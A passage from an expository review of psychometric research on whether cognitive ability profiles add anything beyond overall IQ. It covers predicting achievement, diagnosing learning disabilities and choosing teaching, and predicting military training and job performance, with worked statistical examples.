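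In 1997, McDermott and Glutting had run similar regressions on 640 children who took the WISC-III and 1,250 who took another battery, the Differential Ability Scales. Their outcomes included achievement, classroom learning style and behaviour during testing. They found that ipsative subtest scores added no information to the ordinary subtest scores, which was inevitable because ipsative scores are calculated from the ordinary ones. They also found, though this was not inevitable, that the ordinary subtest scores predicted little beyond the overall score, including for the learning styles that clinicians often hope to read from a profile.

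### Whether an uneven profile spoils the IQ

Defenders of profiles had argued that an IQ score misdescribes a child whose abilities vary widely. In 2007 Fiorello and colleagues built on this argument, asserting that the more a child's scores vary, the less well the overall score predicts achievement, especially in clinical groups.

Watkins, Glutting and Lei (2007) replied in the same journal issue with *Validity of the full-scale IQ when there is significant variability*. They used 412 children from the sample that linked the WISC-III to its achievement test, 136 from the equivalent WISC-IV sample, and 460 in special education. In each sample, they matched children whose index scores differed significantly from one another with children of the same IQ, age, sex and ethnicity whose scores did not. They also matched the children in special education by category of disability.

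A regression for this design can be written as

achievement = a + b × IQ + c × V + d × (IQ × V)

where V is 1 for a child with an uneven profile and 0 for a child with a flat one. If uneven profiles go with better or worse achievement at the average IQ (taking IQ as a deviation from its mean), c will differ from zero. The claim by Fiorello and colleagues concerns d, the interaction. If IQ predicts less well for uneven children, the line that relates achievement to IQ should be flatter for them, and d should be negative. In all three samples IQ predicted reading and mathematics, and neither V nor the interaction added a statistically significant amount.

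The smallest sample could easily have missed a real effect. If the correlation between IQ and achievement were 0.7 for flat profiles and 0.5 for uneven ones, a comparison of two groups of 68 would miss the difference more than half the time. Two groups of 206, as in the largest of the linking samples, would detect it about nine times in ten. The study is therefore good evidence that IQ does not predict achievement much less accurately when the profile is uneven, but it is weaker evidence against a small difference.

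It is also not evidence against shape as a predictor. A study that groups children by scatter puts Ada and Ben, who have opposite profiles, in the same group. If Ada reads a few points better than her IQ predicts and Ben a few points worse, the differences cancel in the group's average.

McGill (2016), in *Invalidating the Full Scale IQ Score*, examined the same concern using the KABC-II, a children's battery that Alan Kaufman helped to write. Its overall score again had a large effect on achievement, and the five broader ability scores consistently added trivial amounts to the prediction. Short-term memory still had a meaningful amount of unique variance after McGill accounted for the general factor, both at ages 7 to 12 and at 13 to 18. The battery therefore measured something specific about children's memory, but this did little to improve predictions of their schoolwork.

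### Twenty-seven regressions

The Wechsler tests cover a limited range of abilities, so a defender of profile analysis could argue that their results are not a fair test of it. The Woodcock-Johnson, an American battery, covers more. It follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a detailed version of the hierarchy of abilities, and its "clusters" are index scores for the broad abilities just below general intelligence.

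In *Incremental validity of the WJ III COG*, McGill and Busse (2015) analysed data from 4,722 children and adolescents in the test's standardisation sample. They entered the overall score first and found that the cluster scores added only limited predictive power. McGill, Canivez and Dombrowski (2026) examined a later edition of the test. They fitted 27 regression models for different achievement outcomes, entering the overall score first and then seven clusters together.

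| Share of variance in achievement | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score, entered first | 27% | 49% | 71% |
| Seven clusters, added together | 1% | 6% | 23% |

The median increment is within the range that Watkins and Glutting reported for profile shape a quarter-century earlier, using a different test. In a typical model, adding the clusters raises the correlation with achievement from 0.70 to 0.74.

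Even 6 per cent may overestimate what profile shape adds. In the fourth edition of the Woodcock-Johnson, the overall score uses seven tests, one for each broad ability, while each cluster uses two. Adding the clusters to a regression therefore also adds seven tests that the overall score leaves out. Some of the improvement in prediction would come from this extra testing, and an overall score based on more tests might have captured part of it.

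The largest increment was 23 per cent, which is high for any regression in this field and would matter for individual children. If the overall score explained 40 per cent of the variance, for example, adding another 23 per cent would cut the typical error from 11.6 points to 9.1. The exceptions to the general pattern were oral expression, listening comprehension and mathematical problem solving, and for all three the intelligence and achievement tests may have overlapped in content.

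### When predictor and outcome overlap

Some cognitive and achievement tests in the fourth edition of the Woodcock-Johnson use similar tasks. One test in the fluid reasoning cluster has children find the missing number in a series, and one in the mathematical problem-solving cluster has them find the missing number in a grid. Children also supply synonyms and antonyms for the cluster that measures verbal knowledge, and name pictures for the one that measures oral expression. A child who knows many words or likes number puzzles will therefore do well on both the predictor and the outcome. The Wechsler tests have the same problem. On the WISC-III, children solved spoken arithmetic problems that counted toward their IQ, which researchers then used to predict mathematics achievement.

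Overlap in content between tests and outcomes inflates a specific ability's contribution most when the outcome is narrow, because the shared content makes up more of that outcome. It also inflates the contribution of the overall score, which includes many of the same tasks. General intelligence explains roughly 50 to 70 per cent of the variation in children's general achievement on standardised tests, according to earlier research reviewed in *Beyond individual tests* (Caemmerer, Reynolds and Keith, 2023), and about 29 to 40 per cent of the variation in school grades. Some drop is natural because grades depend on homework, behaviour and the teacher's judgement. But part of it is probably because grades lack the short questions, unfamiliar examiner and single session that standardised intelligence and achievement tests have in common.

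Some of the overlap between vocabulary and achievement tests is real and should not be subtracted as an artefact. Children need to know the words in a spoken passage to understand it, so vocabulary does contribute to listening comprehension. But a vocabulary score is a less useful predictor the more the two tests resemble each other. If a school counts picture naming as part of oral expression, a low vocabulary score is an early measure of the outcome itself, so it neither explains the child's difficulty nor warns of it. A better study would measure outcomes at least a year later and control for earlier achievement, to see whether verbal knowledge predicts who improves.

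The link between processing speed and writing is also more likely to reflect the tasks than the ability, because it depends on which tests are used. Caemmerer and colleagues note that earlier studies found the link on the Woodcock-Johnson, where the writing tests include a timed one. Both kinds of task also require quick work with a pencil. On recent Wechsler tests, processing speed did not significantly predict spelling or written composition.

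### Research that finds specific effects

Most research on broad abilities and achievement is open to this problem because it has used one intelligence battery and one achievement battery. Caemmerer and colleagues tried to avoid it by combining six intelligence batteries (66 subtests) with three achievement batteries (10 subtests). Their 3,927 participants were aged 6 to 18 and came from seven samples that the publisher Pearson had collected.

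Each child took two of the nine tests, except for 16 who took three. A statistical model can still connect all nine because the samples overlap. For example, one group took tests A and B, and another took B and C. The model represents each ability as a latent variable, which is an estimate of what several subtests have in common once their separate errors are set aside. Verbal knowledge in this study is therefore whatever the verbal subtests of several batteries share, so the quirks of any one vocabulary test matter less. Those quirks can still affect the results, because more than half of the participants (2,223) took the same pair of tests.

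The broad abilities of verbal knowledge and working memory helped to explain achievement in both mathematics and writing. Visual processing and fluid reasoning contributed only to mathematics. Processing speed and learning efficiency, the ability to store and retrieve new information, contributed only to writing. Most of these relations held across the age range. General intelligence also had large indirect effects on both subjects through the broad abilities.

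The subjects differ in plausible ways. Visual processing includes mental rotation, and other research connects spatial skill with a sense of numerical size. Learning efficiency may help children attach sounds to letters, which they need for spelling. The role of fluid reasoning is doubtful, because Caemmerer and colleagues found it hard to separate from general intelligence, as de Jong had on the WISC-V. Its apparent effect on mathematics may therefore be little more than the effect of general intelligence.

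In an earlier meta-analysis, Zaboski and colleagues (2018) also found that general intelligence plays a large role in mathematics, and that fluid reasoning and verbal knowledge are related to mathematics achievement. Verbal knowledge correlated more strongly with mathematics in older children, perhaps because their problems contain more language, while the link between fluid reasoning and mathematical reasoning may weaken with age. The correlation with verbal knowledge can't show by itself whether profiles predict achievement beyond general intelligence, because any measure of verbal knowledge also partly reflects general intelligence.

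The effects in these models look as if they contradict the small increments in the regressions. They mostly don't, as an invented example shows. Suppose that reading depends on two broad abilities, measured without error and scaled to a variance of 1:

reading = 0.5 × verbal + 0.3 × working memory + remainder

General intelligence does not appear, so it has no direct effect at all. But suppose each broad ability is itself 0.8 × g plus a specific part, which makes up the other 36 per cent of its variance. Substituting gives

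reading = 0.64 × g + 0.5 × specific verbal + 0.3 × specific memory + remainder

In this form, g explains 0.64², or 41 per cent, of the variance in reading. The specific part of verbal ability explains 0.25 × 0.36, or 9 per cent, and the specific part of working memory explains 3 per cent. A researcher who fits the first equation can truthfully report that the broad abilities account for the whole effect, while one who fits the second can truthfully report that g accounts for most of it and the specific parts add 12 per cent. That 12 per cent would be smaller with real index scores, because measurement error mainly affects the differences between scores.

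Disagreements over which abilities matter often stem from this choice of equation. *Examining the integrity of measurement of cognitive abilities* attributes much of the inconsistency in this literature to that choice and to mixing latent variables with ordinary test scores. The first equation belongs to a higher-order model, in which g affects subtests only through broad abilities. The second resembles a bifactor model, in which g and the specific abilities are separate and each affects subtests directly. The two models are similar enough mathematically that achievement data alone seldom show which better describes a child's mind.

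### The dispute over the order of entry

Every increment described so far comes from a regression with the overall score entered first, the practice Hale and Fiorello object to.

The variance attributed to a predictor depends on the order in which predictors enter the regression. Suppose IQ correlates 0.70 with reading, the verbal index correlates 0.65 with reading, and the two correlate 0.80 with each other. Together they explain 51.25 per cent of the variance in reading. The verbal index accounts for 42.25 percentage points of that if it enters first, but only 2.25 if it enters after IQ.

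| Credit for explained variance | IQ entered first | Verbal index entered first |
|---|---|---|
| IQ | 49.00% | 9.00% |
| Verbal index | 2.25% | 42.25% |
| Total | 51.25% | 51.25% |

The children and the accuracy of the prediction are the same in both columns. A critic can cite the first column to call the verbal index nearly worthless, while a defender can use the second to argue that most of what IQ seems to explain is verbal ability.

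Hale and Fiorello's alternative is commonality analysis, in which the order of entering predictors doesn't matter. It divides the explained variance into a part unique to each predictor and parts that predictors share, as the tutorial *Making sense of commonality analysis* explains. A predictor's unique part is the amount by which the explained variance falls when that predictor is dropped. Here the unique part is 9 per cent for IQ and 2.25 per cent for the verbal index, which leaves 40 per cent in common. With four index scores there are fifteen parts: four unique, six shared by a pair, four shared by three, and one shared by all. Hale and Fiorello analyse the four indexes without the IQ. They attribute the part common to all four to general intelligence and treat the rest as evidence for more specific abilities. When the common part is small, they conclude that psychologists should interpret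 the indexes rather than the IQ.

The division is arithmetically sound, but the labels given to its components are weak. Joel Schneider's *Playing Statistical Ouija Board with Commonality Analysis* (2008) argues that the method rests on wrong assumptions about what these components mean, so they cannot be read as the influence of general and specific abilities.

The problem shows up if one builds an imaginary population in which the answer is known. Let reading depend on general intelligence alone, with a correlation of 0.7. Let there be four indexes, each of which is 0.8 × g plus something irrelevant to reading. Specific abilities have no effect on reading in this population, so a method that separates general from specific influences should give everything to the common part. The four indexes together explain 43.0 per cent of the variance, and commonality analysis divides it like this:

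| Component | Share of variance in reading |
|---|---|
| Common to all four indexes | 18.1% |
| Shared by exactly three | 10.2% |
| Shared by exactly two | 7.9% |
| Unique to single indexes | 6.8% |

More than half of the explained variance falls outside the component that supposedly represents g, because each index measures g imperfectly. Each index corrects some of the error in the other three, so dropping any one of them makes the regression slightly less accurate, and the analysis counts that loss as a unique contribution. A regression that enters the overall score first gives the correct result for this population. The average of the four indexes explains the full 43.0 per cent, and the separate indexes then add nothing.

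The components can also be negative, which makes them poor measures of how much of the variance in reading an ability accounts for. For example, if one predictor correlates 0.5 with reading, and a second correlates 0.5 with the first but not at all with reading, their shared component is minus 8.3 per cent.

Entering the overall score first still does not identify causes. In a second hypothetical population, reading depends only on verbal ability, again with a correlation of 0.7, and verbal ability correlates 0.8 with IQ. If IQ is entered first, it accounts for 31 per cent of the variance in reading, though it has no influence of its own, and verbal ability adds 18 per cent. Commonality analysis does better here because it correctly gives IQ a unique part of zero. Hale and Fiorello are right that such a case can exist, and that IQ-first regressions would overstate the influence of IQ in it.

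But the increment of 18 per cent in the second population is three times the median that McGill, Canivez and Dombrowski found in actual data. For the increment to fall to about 5 per cent, the correlation between verbal ability and IQ would have to rise from 0.8 to 0.95. The two would then rank children almost identically, and a psychologist would lose little by using either. Small increments therefore leave the causal question open, but they show that the profile seldom improves the estimate much. Another method, relative importance analysis, averages each predictor's contribution over all possible orders of entry, but most of the argument about it concerns job performance.

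Schneider's objection removes the main alternative to entering the overall score first. Defenders of profiles can still reply that a 6 per cent improvement is worth taking because it requires no extra testing, since a school psychologist who has given the whole battery already has the index scores. That would be a good argument if the psychologist had to guess how well the child reads, but usually the child has also taken a reading test, which measures reading directly, without using the IQ or the profile.

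## Diagnosing learning disabilities and choosing teaching from profiles

School psychologists mostly use profiles to decide whether a child who reads badly has a learning disability and how to teach that child. In the United States, the diagnosis brings special education and legal protection. Federal law defines a specific learning disability as a disorder in the "basic psychological processes" and excludes difficulties caused mainly by something else, such as poor eyesight, intellectual disability or inadequate teaching.

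From 1977, schools diagnosing a learning disability had to show a severe gap between a child's ability, usually measured by IQ, and achievement. Researchers found that this gap was unreliable, and that poor readers with and without it hardly differed. As Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018) describe in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, Congress stopped requiring the gap in 2004 and let states use other methods, including "other alternative research-based procedures". The most popular of these look for a pattern of strengths and weaknesses in the child's profile.

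### Why an average difference does not identify a child

Children with learning disabilities have uneven profiles on average. *Intelligence measures as diagnostic tools for children with specific learning disabilities* (Giofrè, Toffalini and colleagues, 2017) reports scores on the WISC-IV, the 2003 Wechsler test, for 1,383 diagnosed Italian children. The children scored clearly higher on verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning (non-verbal problem solving) than on working memory and processing speed. Defenders of profiles rely on averages like these. *The Use of Cognitive Tests in the Assessment of Dyslexia*, for instance, calls imbalanced profiles characteristic of children with dyslexia.

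A difference between group averages can be beyond doubt and still be of little help in diagnosing one child. Suppose a measure of profile shape follows a bell curve in pupils with a disability and in pupils without one, and the averages are half a standard deviation apart. With 2,000 pupils in each group, the difference would be about 16 times its standard error. Yet 31 per cent of the pupils with the disability would look less affected than the average pupil without one. A psychologist who took one pupil at random from each group and used the measure to pick the one with the disability would be right 64 per cent of the time. Researchers call this figure the area under the curve, or AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

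The older Wechsler patterns did no better. ACID means low scores on arithmetic, coding (copying symbols against the clock), information and digit span. SCAD replaces information with symbol search, another speed test. *The Incidence and Utility of the ACID, ACIDS, and SCAD Profiles* (1995) examined both in a large group of referred children. ACID was more common in some clinical groups than in the standardisation sample, but it was rare in all of them, so a psychologist relying on it would miss most of the children it was meant to find. SCAD was no more common in any clinical group than in the standardisation sample, so finding it did not make a disability more likely.

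The Learning Disability Index combines subtests into one number. Watkins, Kush and Schaefer (2002), in *Diagnostic utility of the learning disability index*, compared 2,053 pupils with learning disabilities and 2,200 without, and looked separately at 445 pupils with reading disabilities and 168 with mathematics disabilities. Diagnoses based on the index were correct 55 to 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

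### What a flag means when the disability is rare

Giofrè and colleagues report the best result for a profile measure. They subtracted each child's average on working memory and processing speed from the average on verbal comprehension and perceptual reasoning, and compared the diagnosed children with profiles simulated from the Italian norms. The AUC was 0.75, well above those of the older patterns. Using all four indexes together raised it only to 0.78.

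A psychologist who uses this difference has to choose a cut-off. Sensitivity is the share of children with the disability who reach it, and specificity is the share of children without the disability who do not. At a cut-off of 14 points, sensitivity was 52.5 per cent and specificity 83.3 per cent. The usefulness of a flag also depends on the base rate, which is how common the disability is among the children tested. With a base rate of 5 per cent, 1,000 children would divide like this:

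| | Disability | No disability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 26 | 159 | 185 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 791 | 815 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 26 of the 185 flagged children have the disability, so the positive predictive value is 14 per cent. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged children who do not have the disability, is 97 per cent, but it would be 95 per cent if the psychologist flagged children at random. The rule classifies 817 children correctly, fewer than the 950 a psychologist would classify correctly by never diagnosing anyone. A stricter cut-off of 20 points raises the positive predictive value to 19 per cent but misses 32 of the 50 children with the disability.

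The flag still nearly triples the chance of a disability, from 5 to 14 per cent. In an Italian clinic, where 30 to 50 per cent of the children who come for help eventually receive the diagnosis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 57 to 76 per cent. Giofrè and colleagues conclude that a profile can support the diagnosis but cannot establish it alone.

The specificity is the weak point because they calculated it for ordinary children. The other children in a clinic also have some trouble at school, and their profiles may be just as uneven. In *Low discriminative power of WISC cognitive profile in developmental dyscalculia*, Lunardon, Decarli and colleagues (2023) studied 143 children whom an Italian clinic was assessing for learning disabilities, 43 of whom had dyscalculia, a severe difficulty with mathematics.

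| Index | Dyscalculia: score | Others: score | Dyscalculia: deviation | Others: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 101.4 | 108.0 | +4.7 | +5.3 |
| Perceptual reasoning | 107.1 | 111.6 | +10.4 | +8.9 |
| Working memory | 85.3 | 92.5 | −11.3 | −10.3 |
| Processing speed | 92.7 | 98.9 | −3.9 | −3.9 |

The two groups' deviations from their own averages across the indexes are almost identical, so the children with dyscalculia differed from the others by about six points in elevation but hardly at all in shape. The indexes separated the groups with an AUC of 0.67, which fell to chance when the researchers compared the 43 children with dyscalculia to 43 others with similar IQs and average mathematics achievement. With groups that small, a true AUC of 0.6 could go undetected. The comparison with the 100 other children was also demanding, because 38 of them had a different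 learning disorder, such as dyslexia. The study is therefore stronger evidence against using the profile to tell dyscalculia from other difficulties than against using it to detect learning disability in general.

### Patterns of strengths and weaknesses, step by step

The newer methods look at achievement as well as cognitive scores. The commonest in the United States comes from Dawn Flanagan and colleagues, who call it dual discrepancy/consistency. It grew out of cross-battery assessment, their system for combining subtests from different intelligence tests, and it has five levels:

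1. The psychologist gives standardised achievement tests. At least one score must be below about 90, on a scale where the average is 100.
2. The psychologist rules out other main causes, such as poor hearing or inadequate teaching.
3. The psychologist tests seven broad abilities, ideally with two subtests for each. At least one ability must also be weak.
4. Software checks the pattern. General ability must be average or better. The weak ability and the weak school subject must both be significantly and unusually far below a composite of the child's stronger abilities. Research must also link the weak ability to the weak subject, as it links memory span to reading.
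5. A team decides whether the child needs special education.

A child passes only by meeting the criteria at every level. Beaujean and colleagues complain that the software's formulas are proprietary and have never been peer-reviewed. They also doubt that the pattern marks a disability, because it is so common. Among more than 7,000 people in a nationally representative sample, 42 per cent had a cognitive weakness by the third level's criteria, and 37 per cent had an academic weakness too. The fourth level would exclude many of these people. In *Applying the Discrepancy Consistency Method on CAS-2*, which uses a related method, 31.5 per cent of 438 ordinary sixth-graders in Cyprus had a cognitive "disorder", but only 8 to 10 per cent also had an academic one.

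In James Hale and Catherine Fiorello's simpler concordance/discordance model, the psychologist picks a cognitive strength, a cognitive weakness and a weak school subject. The strength must be significantly higher than the two weaknesses, which must not differ significantly from each other. If every test has a reliability of 0.90, a significant difference is about 13 points. A child who scores 104 for fluid reasoning, 88 for working memory and 90 for reading meets all three conditions, with differences of 16, 14 and 2. If the same child scores 92 on another reading test, the gap between fluid reasoning and reading shrinks to 12 and the child no longer meets the model's criteria for a learning disability.

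Jack Naglieri's version uses a test battery with no vocabulary, general information or arithmetic questions. *PASS Theory of Intelligence and Its Measurement Using the Cognitive Assessment System* presents leaving these out as a way to compare ability with achievement without the overlap in content found in the Wechsler and Woodcock-Johnson tests.

### How accurate the method is

Karla Stuebing and colleagues tested all three versions by simulation in 2012. They generated true scores for imaginary children, added the measurement error of typical tests, and checked whether the children each method picked from the observed scores also had the pattern in their true scores. *Cognitive Discrepancy Models for Specific Learning Disabilities Identification* (Taylor, Miciak and colleagues, 2017) reports that the median positive predictive value, the share of picked children who truly had the pattern,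 was 22 per cent, with a range from 1 to 56. The median negative predictive value, the share of the other children who truly lacked it, was 99 per cent. The simulation favoured the methods by assuming that every child with the true pattern had a disability, so all the mistakes came from measurement error.

Defenders have two good objections. The first comes from *Optimizing Cross-Battery Assessment Procedures For Reading-Based Specific Learning Disorder Diagnosis* (Roman, 2016), which points out that Stuebing and colleagues used the base rate of the general population, whereas psychologists test children whom a parent or teacher has already referred. A new simulation with a referred population gave positive predictive values of 71 to 93 per cent. As in the Italian clinic, positive predictive values rose but negative predictive values fell, here to between 43 and 80 per cent. At 43 per cent,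 more than half of the children whom the method cleared would have the disability.

The other objection is that many of the counted errors are too small to matter. In 2024 Joel Schneider, who supervised Roman's thesis and had earlier criticised Hale and Fiorello's commonality analysis, simulated 10 million cases with Flanagan and Niileksela for *The effect of measurement error on the positive predictive value*. In most of the "errors", the observed and true scores lay on opposite sides of a strict cut-off, but both were within a typical measurement error of it. A child with a true score of 91 and an observed score of 89 counts as a false positive, though nobody would describe the child differently. The researchers recommend a buffer zone around each cut-off and show that decisions are more reliable the farther scores are from the cut-off.

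This is a sound defence of the scores as descriptions, but it helps less with eligibility, because a child either gets special education or does not. A psychologist who applies the buffer must leave many cases undecided, and those cases then have to be settled by something other than the profile.

Results from real test scores do not depend on a simulated definition of disability. *Classification agreement analysis of Cross-Battery Assessment* (Kranzler, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) used scores from 300 people aged 6 to 19 from the Woodcock-Johnson III to test whether a weakness in a particular ability, within an otherwise average profile, went with a weakness in the school subject that theory ties to it. Flanagan and Schneider replied that the study misapplied the method and relied on single subtests. *Further Examination of a Critical Assumption Underlying the Dual-Discrepancy/Consistency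 Approach* (Kranzler, Gilbert and colleagues, 2019) repeated the work with composite scores, the method's own software and three samples of 300, and again found low sensitivity and positive predictive value. *Simulation of LD Identification Accuracy* (Miciak, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) also found that averaging several tests of each ability improved classification by only about two percentage points in Hale and Fiorello's model.

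| Analysis | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuebing and colleagues, simulation (median) | – | – | 22% | 99% |
| Miciak and colleagues, simulation with one test per ability (median) | 49% | 99% | 49% | 94% |
| Kranzler and colleagues, 2016, real scores (mean) | 21% | 92% | 34% | 89% |
| Roman, simulation of referred pupils (range) | – | – | 71–93% | 43–80% |

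The low sensitivity, 21 per cent, is unsurprising if children can read badly for any of five reasons, because no single cognitive weakness would then be present in most poor readers. The positive predictive value of 34 per cent is also better than chance, since the averages imply that roughly 15 per cent of all participants were weak in a given subject. But two-thirds of the people with a cognitive weakness did not have the matching academic weakness, which is hard to reconcile with a method that treats the cognitive weakness as the cause.

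It is also uncertain whether cognitive abilities affect achievement or achievement affects cognitive abilities. In a study that Beaujean and colleagues describe, Watkins and others tested pupils referred for special education, then tested them again about three years later. Earlier reading and mathematics scores were the best predictors of later ones. Cognitive scores also predicted later achievement to some extent, but a model in which early achievement influenced later cognitive scores fitted almost equally well. For example, a child may fall behind in vocabulary because they read little.

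### Whether two psychologists would agree

In 2014 Jeremy Miciak and colleagues applied Flanagan's method and Hale and Fiorello's method to middle-school pupils who had made poor progress in a reading programme. Between 17 and 48 per cent of the pupils qualified as having a learning disability, depending on the method and the cut-off for low achievement. Agreement between the methods on which pupils qualified was low, with a kappa of −0.04 to 0.31, and in three of the four comparisons it was no better than chance.

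The choice of achievement tests also affects the diagnosis. In 2015 Miciak and others applied Hale and Fiorello's model twice to second-graders who had responded poorly to reading teaching, keeping the same cognitive scores and changing only the achievement tests. Both sets of achievement tests were reliable and measured the same reading skills, and their scores correlated highly with each other, but the chance-corrected agreement (kappa) between the two sets of decisions was 0.29. In the example above, a two-point difference between reading tests was enough to reverse the decision.

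Taylor and colleagues then simulated this change of tests under 72,738 combinations of reliability and correlation, with 10,000 children in each. A child identified by one battery had a one-in-three to three-in-five chance of being identified by the other. Less reliable achievement tests lowered this agreement by 0.13 on average. Less reliable cognitive tests raised it slightly, probably because both batteries used the same cognitive scores and so contained the same errors.

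### Choosing teaching to fit a profile

Even an unreliable diagnosis would be useful if it led to better teaching. It could do so if there were an aptitude-treatment interaction, meaning that pupils with different profiles learn most from different methods. Suppose pupils with weak working memory gain 4 points from method A and 8 from method B, while other pupils gain 8 from A and 6 from B. A school should then test working memory and assign pupils accordingly. If pupils with weak working memory instead gain 4 points from A and 6 from B, while the others gain 8 from A and 10 from B, working memory predicts how much a pupil will learn, but every pupil should get method B. A correlation between a cognitive score and progress is therefore not enough to justify matching teaching to profiles.

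Burns, Petersen-Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Meta-analysis of Academic Interventions Derived from Neuropsychological Data*, combined 37 articles in which researchers used test data to select pupils for teaching or to design it. They expressed the effects in standard deviations:

| Data used | Effect |
|---|---|
| Cognitive functions | 0.17 |
| Reading fluency | 0.43 |
| Phonological awareness | 0.48 |

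Phonological awareness is the ability to hear and manipulate the sounds in words. On an achievement scale with a standard deviation of 15, these effects are 2.6, 6.5 and 7.2 points. Burns and colleagues conclude that teachers should base their teaching plans on direct measures of academic skill rather than cognitive tests.

The comparison is less direct than that conclusion suggests, because only 14 per cent of the articles, or about five, used the data to design teaching. The rest used them for screening. About nine of the articles concerned cognitive functions. Phonological awareness is also hard to classify. Flanagan's system lists it as a cognitive ability, under auditory processing, so a defender of cognitive testing could count its effect, the largest in the table, as a success. But teachers can train it directly as part of reading, and the Wechsler indexes do not measure it.

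Stuebing and colleagues (2015) combined 28 studies of reading programmes for young children at risk of difficulties to examine whether cognitive characteristics predict who responds to teaching. These characteristics correlated 0.31 with the rate of growth in reading and 0.21 with simple gains, but only 0.15 (about 2 per cent of the variance) with final reading once the analysis controlled for initial reading skill. Earlier reviews, summarised in *Neuroimaging of Reading Intervention*, had linked poor response to weak phonological awareness, slow naming, memory and IQ, and had found that initial reading skill predicted gains. The 2015 result suggests that once a teacher knows how well a child reads, cognitive scores add little to predictions of the child's progress.

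In 2016, Miciak and colleagues came closer to testing the strengths-and-weaknesses method itself, with struggling fourth-grade readers. Among pupils who read equally well before the programme, knowing whether they met the criteria for a learning disability helped very little in predicting how well they read after it. The teaching was not designed around the pupils' profiles, so this is evidence about the diagnosis more than about matched teaching.

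### Profiles as a source of hypotheses

Flanagan, Hale and Fiorello would say that much of this research misrepresents their method, because it applies a formula to a file of scores and leaves out the steps that follow. Flanagan and colleagues hold that scores mean nothing until a skilled examiner interprets them alongside observations of the child. Hale and Fiorello, like Kaufman, treat a low score as a hypothesis to check against other evidence. The psychologist then recommends a change in teaching, watches whether the child improves, and revises the hypothesis if not. An initial error matters less if one of these later steps corrects it.

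Beaujean and colleagues accept that a psychologist could use a profile to form a hypothesis, but argue that the psychologist then needs separate data to confirm it. In practice, psychologists often use the same scores for both. Beaujean and colleagues cite the published case of "Amanda", who scored 89 in mathematics fluency. Flanagan and colleagues used clinical judgement to treat this score as a strength, though the method's cut-off would make it a weakness. Such flexible judgement might correct a mistake in the scores, but it might also let a psychologist keep a favoured explanation that the scores contradict.

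The last step in Hale and Fiorello's procedure also weakens the case for starting with a cognitive profile. If a teacher tries a method, measures progress every week and switches methods if the child isn't improving, the child may do equally well without a profile. To improve on this, the profile has to lead the teacher to a successful method sooner, or to one that nobody would otherwise have tried.

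A randomised trial could test that. All the pupils would take the full battery and get the same hours of skilled teaching, with regular checks on progress. Teachers would plan from the achievement tests alone for half the pupils, and from the profile as well for the other half. Independent examiners would compare the two groups' reading a year later. To test one specific interaction, a trial would instead randomly assign pupils with two kinds of profile to two teaching methods. If each kind did 0.2 standard deviations better with its matched method than with the other, the trial would need about 800 pupils for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the interaction, or about 400 if initial reading scores explained half the variance in the results. Many small studies could therefore miss a small benefit from matching.

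In 2018 Beaujean and colleagues found no compelling evidence that Flanagan's method improved pupils' education, and noted that its proponents acknowledged this. Later work by the method's defenders has mostly concerned diagnosis. Schneider and colleagues' 2024 simulation made a better case for the scores, but a simulation cannot show which teaching works. *WAIS-IV Cognitive Profiles in Italian University Students with Dyslexia*, from 2025, again presents the profile as additional evidence for a diagnosis. A psychologist who recommends a teaching method in 2026 because a child's working memory score is relatively low is still relying on clinical experience and a plausible theory. The child's errors in reading aloud are a more direct guide to what to teach next.

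## Job performance, training and assigning people to jobs

Employers often have to choose among applicants who have never done the job, so a profile of abilities may be more useful to them than to a school, which can test a child's reading directly. The armed forces have some of the best data on whether profiles help, because they test every recruit, train large numbers of people for the same jobs and grade them at the end of training.

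### "Not much more than g"

In 1991 Malcolm Ree and James Earles published *Predicting Training Success: Not Much More Than g*, a study of 78,041 US Air Force recruits. The recruits had taken the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB), which the US military uses to select recruits and assign them to jobs. The outcomes were final grades in 82 training courses.

Ree and Earles converted the battery's ten subtest scores into ten uncorrelated scores called principal components. The first component is the weighted sum of the subtests that captures the most variance. Because the subtests all correlate positively, it is close to an ordinary overall score, and Ree and Earles used it as their measure of g. The other nine each contrast some subtests with others, so they describe the shape of the profile. The first component was the best predictor, and adding the other nine improved prediction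 only slightly.

In 1994 Ree, Earles and Mark Teachout applied the same method to job performance. They studied 1,036 enlistees in seven Air Force jobs and measured performance with work samples, in which observers watch people do tasks from the job. The specific components again improved prediction by a small but statistically significant amount. Wee (2018), in *Aligning Predictor-Criterion Bandwidths*, puts the typical gain in this research at about 2 per cent of the variance. Some of that gain could be due to chance. The Air Force courses had about 950 recruits each on average, and in a group of that size nine components with no predictive value would appear to explain about half a percentage point of the variance.

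Many psychologists considered it settled that g is the main reason ability tests predict performance at work and in training. *Role of Mental Abilities and Conscientiousness in Explaining College Grades* still gives this explanation, while noting recent calls to re-examine it.

### Sharing the credit among correlated abilities

In 2010, Jonas Lang and colleagues published the most influential challenge to the view that general intelligence (g) predicts job performance better than specific abilities do. They combined earlier studies and used relative importance analysis, which doesn't automatically attribute to g the variance that it shares with specific abilities. In this analysis, g accounted for only 10.9 to 28.6 per cent of the variance in job performance that the tests explained, and it was not consistently the most important predictor.

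One version of the method averages each predictor's contribution over every order of entry. Statisticians call these averages general dominance weights. In the earlier example, IQ contributes 49 per cent when entered first and 9 per cent when entered second, an average of 29 per cent. The verbal index contributes 42.25 and 2.25 per cent, an average of 22.25 per cent. The averages add up to the 51.25 per cent that the two predictors explain together.

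Another version, relative weights, replaces the predictors with uncorrelated variables that resemble them as closely as possible. It calculates how much of the outcome each new variable explains, then divides that amount among the original predictors according to how strongly each is related to the new variable. With two predictors, both versions give the same results, here 29 and 22.25 per cent. With more, they nearly always rank the predictors in the same order, as Wee notes, and relative weights are easier to compute.

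Sharing credit this way can give credit to abilities that add nothing beyond g. Suppose that workers' performance depends on g alone, with a correlation of 0.5, and that their employer can measure g perfectly. The employer also tests six specific abilities, each of which correlates 0.7 with g and is related to performance only through g. If g enters first, it explains 25 per cent of the variance and the six abilities add nothing. Averaging over all orders gives g 38 per cent of the credit and the specific abilities 62 per cent, because in most orders at least one of them enters before g and gets credit for variance that g would have explained. With only two specific abilities, g would get 62 per cent, so its apparent importance depends on how many other tests the researcher includes.

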